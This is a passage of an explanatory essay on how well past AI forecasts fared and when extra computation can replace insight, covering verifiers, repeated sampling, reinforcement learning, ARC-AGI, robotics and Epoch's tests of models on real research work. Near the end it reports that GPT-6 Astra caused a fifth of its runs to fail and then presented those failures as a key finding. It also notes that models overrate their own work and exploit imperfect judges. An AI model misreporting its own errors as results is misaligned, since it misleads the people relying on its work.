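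Researchers surveyed in 2016 were most wrong about mathematics. Their median estimate was 35 years for an AI to win the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and 50 years for one to produce theorems worthy of the top journals. AI was proving such theorems within about ten years, although the milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems itself.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey, from 2019. Researchers expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had, including the Putnam mathematics competition by 29.3 years and proving journal-worthy theorems by 11.9. Yet the date for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, it went from 2062 to 2076, though the group is so small that the change could be chance.

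Zhang and colleagues counted only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by January 2022, when researchers had expected about four. The difference could be due to chance. One of the two, playing Atari video games, came 13 years before the date researchers had given in 2016. Scoring also takes judgement, as Levermore marked beating professionals at all Atari games as not yet achieved.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the respondent's knowledge does. Researchers who were asked in 2016 how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI typically said 40 years. Others were asked how likely it was within 40 years, and they typically said 30%. Forecasts that change this much with the wording aren't precise enough to distinguish one decade from the next.

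### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts in AI and other fields and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI's 2025 olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%, close to Paul Christiano's figure. AI models also did better than expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The average probability given to these four outcomes was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts.

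These four misses probably count as fewer than four independent errors, since the fast improvement of language models caused them all. The forecasters also overestimated green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues".

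A different group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who predicted, around the end of 2024, where AI would stand a year later.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
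| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly due to timing. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI's o3 came out during the survey period and scored higher than the median prediction made before its release. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. The group was also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half.

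The institute also runs a regular panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems each with a million-dollar reward. The most confident quarter gave 81% or more, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). By November 2026, AI had produced solutions to two of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The panel's forecast for 2030, which the news site Aigazine gives as 20%, is a better test than the one for 2040, because an early success does not refute a 60% chance by 2040.

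The panel's forecasts for 2026 have also predicted slower progress than has occurred so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In April and May, the median expert expected this limit to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

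Some prominent optimists have been wrong in the other direction. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the Ledger considers the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five and judged four wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, the olympiad gold medal, came true. Five loud predictions are a tiny, slanted sample, but they show that forecasts can still set dates too early even while surveys of experts err towards caution.

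### Which way the errors went

Until about 1973, the best-known dated forecasts gave dates that were too early, often by decades, while the typical computer scientist was more cautious and closer to the truth. From the late 1980s, some forecasts for chess and Go were too early and others too late, and apart from Hut's, they were seldom wrong by much more than ten years. The researchers of 2016 predicted the overall pace of the next six years well but expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. Since 2022, most expert forecasts of what AI models can do have also underestimated the pace of progress.

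Because the errors have changed direction, the latest ones are hard to use for correcting new forecasts. AI researchers learned caution from the failures of the 1960s, and Muehlhauser's collection contains only three published dates for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Someone who now moves every forecast earlier because the last few predicted too late a date could overcorrect in the same way.

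Dated forecasts with probabilities can at least show such a drift, because scorers can count both the hits and the misses. We can't calculate a success rate for undated claims of "never", but a counterexample can refute one regardless of how the claims were selected. One program that learned about the world from text is enough to show that Bar-Hillel's argument failed, no matter how many other sceptics were right.

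## When can more computation stand in for insight?

Past forecasts are a poor guide to new ones unless we also know why computation succeeded where it did. The simplest case is a program that makes many attempts at a problem and keeps one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

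1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If independent attempts each have a probability p = 0.001 of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give 99%. A program that is right once in a thousand times can therefore match an expert who is nearly always right, as long as each attempt takes little computing time and there is a way to identify the right answer. But an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts. If p is 10⁻²⁰, a computer that makes a billion attempts a second needs about 2,200 years to reach an even chance.

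### Picking out the right answer

Suppose the program makes 100,000 attempts at p = 0.001, and a verifier passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It passes all 100 right answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many of both, and the figure stays at 9%. In general, if the verifier passes a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

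pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates the chance that a program ends up with a right answer when it picks at random among the answers a verifier accepts. This is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is right. More attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted answer, but not the chance that it is right.

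In this example, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 9,000 if 90% of the accepted answers were to be right. If the program succeeded a tenth as often, the limit would be one in 90,000. Harder problems therefore need better verifiers as well as more attempts, which is one reason proof checkers have been so useful in mathematics.

Trying many candidates works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Anyone with a verifier can build a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, so the extra work of solving over checking is the work of searching. The P versus NP question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search when checking is quick.

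Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of producing two networks that differ in structure. Drawing them with different numbers of links is enough, but nobody knows a fast method that can tell whether two networks differ for every possible pair.

### What a guide is worth

A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ combinations. A guide that narrows each dial to two digits leaves 2²⁰, or about a million. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, a burglar can set the dials one at a time in at most 200 trials.

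Such a guide may rule out the right option, as early chess programs could when they skipped moves that looked poor. A learned guide usually reduces this risk by giving each option a probability instead of ruling any out. If it picks the right option half the time at each of 20 steps, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million. If it picks the right option 90% of the time, an attempt succeeds 12% of the time, and 20 attempts give a 93% chance of success. That improvement helps as much as a computer about 127,000 times faster. It comes from knowledge of the problem, whether a person supplied it or a network learned it.

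### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether language models solve more problems when given many attempts. They generated up to 10,000 answers to each mathematics and programming problem and measured the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. On a harder set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

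If all the faults had been equally hard, 250 attempts at 15.9% would have fixed practically every one. The sampling formula applies to a single problem, so using it with an average success rate ignores how much problems differ in difficulty. In an example Iyengar gives from the same data, one model solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if the problems were equally hard. The actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues also tested eight models from a family called Pythia on competition programming, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. They attribute this to the models having seen little code in training.

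Choosing the right answer from many attempts was a separate obstacle. When a small Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But with the best automatic method of choosing a final answer, whether majority vote or a trained scorer, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't pick out a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers stayed at 38%.

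Programs are relatively easy to check because one can run them, but tests miss some bugs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests and put them through much more thorough tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o on its first attempt, so no number of attempts would have let those models match it.

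Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. The problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, where each attempt is unlikely to be correct and a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than on easier problems.

Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with only 1.5% of those written by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Vicuna-7B's passing programs are still less likely to be correct, because far more of its programs are wrong to begin with.

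### Newer models with larger budgets

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap models extra run-time computation and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once, on 350 tasks. Each cheap model wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, and 457 of the 500 sets of three contained at least one correct program.

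| How the program to submit was chosen | Correct submissions |
|---|---|
| The model judged its own programs | 376 |
| The same, but with the first program submitted if the model made no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passed the most of the problem's published examples | 453 |

The published examples are an incomplete test, but they worked better than the model's judgement and cost almost nothing. The models had no such test in mathematics. There, the best cheap model solved 52 of 60 problems with extra computation, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57. At full prices, the cheap model also cost more per problem, at $0.176 compared with $0.103.

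Extra computation did not raise the average score on tasks in which agents used apps or a computer terminal. An agent that has changed something can't just discard the attempt and start again. But many of the weaker models failed before starting because they produced no usable plan, so the result is poor evidence about what good planning could achieve.

Stronger models seem to use large computing budgets better. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. Larger budgets helped substantially in cybersecurity and research-level mathematics, among other fields, and newer models made more progress with them. But on medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically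 underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The institute found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

According to *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a model that reasons for longer or answers again uses only what is already in its network and the question. It gets new information when it runs a test or searches a database.

The gains require a lot of computation. In cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of computation added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, going from 20% to 60% takes eight doublings, or 256 times the computation. Longer tasks also require many more tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. According to The Decoder, an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes an expert a minute, millions on one that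 takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Going from a minute to an hour thus multiplies the expert's time by 60 and the agent's tokens by about a thousand.

Some systems score each attempt instead of only passing or failing it, so a failed attempt can still guide the next one. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and an automatic scorer picks which ones to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how mathematicians used it mostly to evolve search programs. The expensive model designs the search, and ordinary processors then run it on a large scale at low cost. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), the model also continues to train on the one problem it is trying to solve. This method set records on several problems, including one of Erdős's, for a few hundred dollars each.

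### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led a language model to successful attempts, which makes the model a better guide for the search. Researchers disagree about whether this training can teach a model anything new.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rare correct answers on 25 hard problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

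Training can make a model more accurate on its first attempt but reduce the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average success rate is 3% with one attempt and 96% with 256. If training raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero, the average becomes 30% with one attempt but only 50% with 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder real case, in which training raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. This loss isn't inevitable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes a model that improved with both one attempt and 32.

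A widely used training method has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so training has trouble with the problems that would require a new ability. There are several ways around this.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles about sorting robots in a programming language they had made up, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A small model solved none of them in 128 attempts each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. They then gave partial credit for each test the model's program passed, and switched to pass-or-fail once the model had made some progress. For about 450 more training steps it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%.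 This is good evidence against the view that training can only sharpen what a model already does, although the puzzles were all of one type.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then trained them as usual. The share of problems the models solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary training lowered it by half a point. A stronger model wrote the solutions, so the new ability did not come from computation alone.

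A bigger budget can be enough by itself. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on nine million text games. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. When players in the games switched to the hammer in time in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch.

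The researchers could predict from the original model how many groups of attempts would include a win with the hammer. A run had an even chance of learning the switch if that number was about 35. They then repeated the 1-in-232 case with four and eight times the budget. The rule predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would succeed, and 15 did.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that it makes no sense to ask in general whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because the answer depends on what the original model can already reach. That depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually contain the right answer. Training that raises the chance of success per attempt from one in a billion to one in two may add nothing that was strictly impossible before, but it makes an impractical search practical.

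People disagree about how much such training achieves for its cost. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more run-time computation. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this ratio are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

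### Conditions that favour computation

Computation can replace a person's insight most easily when four conditions hold: answers can be checked quickly and reliably, simulation is fast or data are plentiful, partial successes earn credit, and the problem has a structure that a model can learn. The table applies the first three conditions to tasks from earlier sections.

| Task | Checking | Simulation or data | Partial credit |
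|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules decide who won | Up to 200 million positions a second | Pieces won, safety of the king |
| Go | The rules decide who won | Millions of games of self-play | Estimated chance of winning |
| Protein structure | Comparison with laboratory measurements | About 170,000 known structures | Distance of each atom from its place |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | About 80 million formal statements | Estimate of how much remains to prove |
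| Translation | No conclusive check | Billions of sentences | Each word predicted correctly |

Learnable structure isn't in the table because it is hard to judge in advance. Go experts in 1997 could not have known that a network could learn to recognise a strong position. Usually the only way to find out is to train a model and test it on new cases.

Computation can stand in for insight even when a task doesn't meet every condition. Translation succeeded without a conclusive check because the next words in each training sentence served as the answers. The Pythagorean triples problem had little usable structure, but the computer could go through all the remaining cases. A task that meets none of the conditions is much more likely to keep requiring insight.

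Of the conditions for replacing insight with computation, people most often overestimate the ability to check answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) holds that a good verifier must be accurate, use few resources and be hard to fool, and that such verifiers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Elsewhere, developers use human raters or other models as judges. In a simulation where a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with real quality, picking the best-scoring of 4,096 answers brought half the gain of a perfect judge, which is still useful. But if developers train a model to maximize such a judge's scores, the scores keep rising while real quality peaks and then falls, because the model learns to produce answers that the judge overrates.

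### Problems that defeat search and insight alike

A common type of encryption key has 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A billion computers that each tested a trillion keys a second would take about 11 billion years to try them all. Checking a guess is easy, since the right key turns the message into readable text. But in a good cipher, a key with one wrong digit produces the same kind of gibberish as any other wrong key, so a failed guess doesn't show how close it was. Keys are also random, so a model can't learn to predict new ones from old ones.

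A person has no advantage over a computer in finding a cipher's random key, because the key contains nothing to understand. Insight could help only if the cipher had a flaw, and a computer could then exploit that flaw too.

Factoring is a less extreme case, because whole numbers have plenty of structure. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes from the product is practically impossible, though multiplying them to check the answer takes a split second. Insight has led to much better factoring algorithms, but no published method for ordinary computers is fast enough for numbers of this size.

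Perfect chess is also out of reach. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, after examining a tiny fraction of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Chess has about 10²⁴ times as many positions, and nobody knows whether White can force a win. People have no advantage here, since even the best players lose to imperfect programs.

For some games, a short argument replaces the search. The mathematician John Nash noticed that an extra stone never hurts a player in Hex and that the game can't end in a draw. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, although the argument doesn't show which moves to play.

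The argument doesn't carry over to chess, where draws are common and having to move can be a disadvantage. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins a version of chess played on larger and larger boards grows exponentially with board size. Their proof covers every step-by-step method, whether a computer or a person carries it out.

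## Which abilities are now said to resist more computation?

Neither people nor machines can break strong ciphers or play perfect chess. Most current claims about the limits of computation instead concern things people do fairly easily, such as solving a new puzzle, interpreting a picture, handling a cup or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Few of these claims include a date, and test results have already contradicted some of them.

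### Puzzles nobody has seen before

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "colour in every closed shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Chollet argued that larger models and more training data would not be enough, because a solver has to adapt to a problem unlike the ones it trained on, but he set no deadline for this prediction.

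He also designed the puzzles to resist brute force, but search was the first method to make progress on them. Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest, in 2020, with a program that solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. He had written about 140 operations on grids, such as cropping and mirroring, and the program tried chains of them until it found one that worked on all of a puzzle's examples. (There are nearly 400 million possible chains of four operations.) Scaling up language models worked much less well during the test's first five years. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024.

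In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from the new kind of model, not from the extra run-time computation. OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training, and the version it later released scored about 53%. Chollet could still argue that scaling up the older models had failed, but o3 was a language model with further training, and many people had expected ARC to require something quite different.

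| Test | Task | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | 20% by search, 2020; 5% by GPT-4o, 2024 | Above 90% by GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 24% in the 2025 contest | 91% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1%, March 2026 | 81% in the standard setup, 100% with a developer's own memory system, December 2026 |

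Plain search has had less success on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that looks for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 contest winner used neural networks and solved 24% of a private set at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score a year later was 91.25%.

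*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems of 2026, whose agents write programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the results. Wind's program also generated and tested candidates, but it used a fixed list of operations to propose them, while Frieder's system uses a language model. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder attributes this to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

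ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

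In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depended on how much the model could remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Increasing its reasoning effort from low to maximum raised its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. It also cut the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000, perhaps because better plans needed fewer turns. With OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the score was at least 96.7% at every level of effort. So memory was the main obstacle in the standard setup, and more reasoning only partly made up for it.

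ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that won a game would continue to need many more moves than a person to find out how the game worked. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison favored people, since the median covered only those who completed the level. ARC Prize says the expectation still holds for brute-force approaches, so it has survived as a claim about method but not as one about performance.

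The model's notes suggest how it did this. It recorded each game as a compact set of rules and positions, and planned moves in its own shorthand. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Once it had a model of the game, ordinary search could find the moves. GPT-6 Astra understood these games better than KataGo understands when a group of stones is safe, if understanding is judged by transfer to new cases.

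These games lack two of the conditions that favour computation, since there is little data about each game and few signs of partial success. But they are small and entirely predictable, and an agent can test a guess by making a move. ARC Prize accepts that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The test's next version, planned for early 2027, is about tasks that require new ideas, which its designers call the "invention gap". Until they publish it, the claim that machines can't come up with new ideas is too vague to test, and AI's recent work in mathematics is already evidence against a broad reading of it.

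### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which questioned whether models that write out long reasoning can really reason. They tested such models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

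The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles, but did better on moderately difficult ones. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Apple team suggested that such models might face "fundamental barriers" to reasoning that generalises, but gave no date and no level of performance that future models would fail to reach.

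A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of the answer doubles with each disc. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time. The chance of a perfect answer is then 0.999 to the power of the number of moves:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 6 in a thousand trillion |

If a model has learned the method but makes occasional mistakes, its accuracy should therefore collapse suddenly. But this doesn't explain everything the Apple team found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The Apple team thought the model's training data contained few examples of the river-crossing puzzle.

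The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, partly as a joke, and later admitted that it contained mistakes. But it made two good points. The larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross safely in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had still marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that prints the whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

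His other objection, that the answers were too long for the models' output limits, explains less. At ten tokens a move, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000. Answers would exceed the limit only from about 13 discs, and the models were failing before that. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests in July 2025. The models they tested still had trouble with about eight discs, but solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable.

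That November Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In each call they gave a model the method and asked for one move, and they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of the others. If a model is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is about 1 in 99ᵏ. With k = 3 that is roughly one in a million per move, so the chance of a perfect solution is only 34%, but with k = 4 it is 99%.

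People supplied the method and divided up the work, so the model did not reason its way through a new puzzle, but the result does show that occasional errors need not limit the length of a solution. The Tower of Hanoi meets every condition that favours computation, since its rules are exact and a program can check each move. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules as well as follow them, also make a fundamental barrier seem unlikely.

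### Seeing what is in a picture

Claims about vision have more recent support. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slight variations of a question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text.

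A model with a 97% chance of answering any question correctly would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time, so the drop from about 97% to 86% is less severe than it sounds. The drop still matters to someone who relies on a model all day, and it supports Kelly and colleagues' argument that benchmarks usually measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The choice of questions also makes these models look weaker than they would on a random sample of easy questions.

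The finding about reasoning is a method claim, and it has a good explanation. A model first turns a picture into numbers and then reasons from those. If the numbers don't record which of two crossing lines is on top, a longer chain of reasoning can't recover it. More computation might still help if the model uses it to process the picture again. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 could already enlarge part of a picture, which gives a model information it would otherwise have to guess.

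Vision models have lacked suitable data. An online caption may describe a picture as "children playing in a park" without mentioning how many children there are or who stands behind whom. Developers can make up for this by having computers draw scenes and label every detail. Progress has been quick in any case. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models to count crossings between lines, say whether circles overlapped and do other simple visual tasks, and the models averaged about 58%. The two tests contain different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but it would be rash to assume that perception will remain a limit.

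### Hands

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that adult intelligence tests are easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks, who replied to Sutton's essay on computation, makes the most specific version of this claim today. In his 2018 list of dated predictions, he wrote that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that robots can't learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, which is how several companies hope to teach them. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video records none of what they sense.

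Brooks argues that robots lack the data they need. It is usually easy to check whether a robot has succeeded at a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. But a real robot practises no faster than a person does, and it breaks things. Simulations run much faster but are less accurate about friction, soft materials and when a finger starts to slip.

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a real Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation. An ordinary algorithm decided which faces to turn. The hand completed about 60% of typical attempts and 20% of the hardest ones. Simulation can therefore supply some of what video lacks, although this was an enormous amount of practice for one object.

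General-purpose language models can now also control a robot's body, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be ten points higher or lower. The result is strong evidence against the view that models trained largely on text would be unable to control a body at all. It provides little evidence about Brooks's prediction, which concerns real hands and has a deadline that is still a few years away.

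### Research and judgement

Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath problems, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. In the first round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standard they apply to each other's work.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A task with a score of 65% has still failed, because someone has to find and repair the other 35%. The models may have met the easier requirements, so more than 35% of the difficulty may remain. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output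 so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that the code ran would not have caught this mistake in reasoning.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

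That preference is the most informative of these failures. A model that can distinguish good research from bad could write fifty drafts and keep the best, much as a program can generate proofs until a checker accepts one. Extra drafts help much less if the model overrates its own work.

Epoch's researchers don't present this as a permanent limit. In February, Anson Ho tested AI on tasks from his own job and estimated when it would manage them. It failed all of them, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. One task was copying an article from Google Docs onto two websites, footnotes included. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* gives Ho's estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do this as 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the middle of 2028. Epoch has already dropped the task of making a basic chart from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right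 on the first try.

### Does the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks last?

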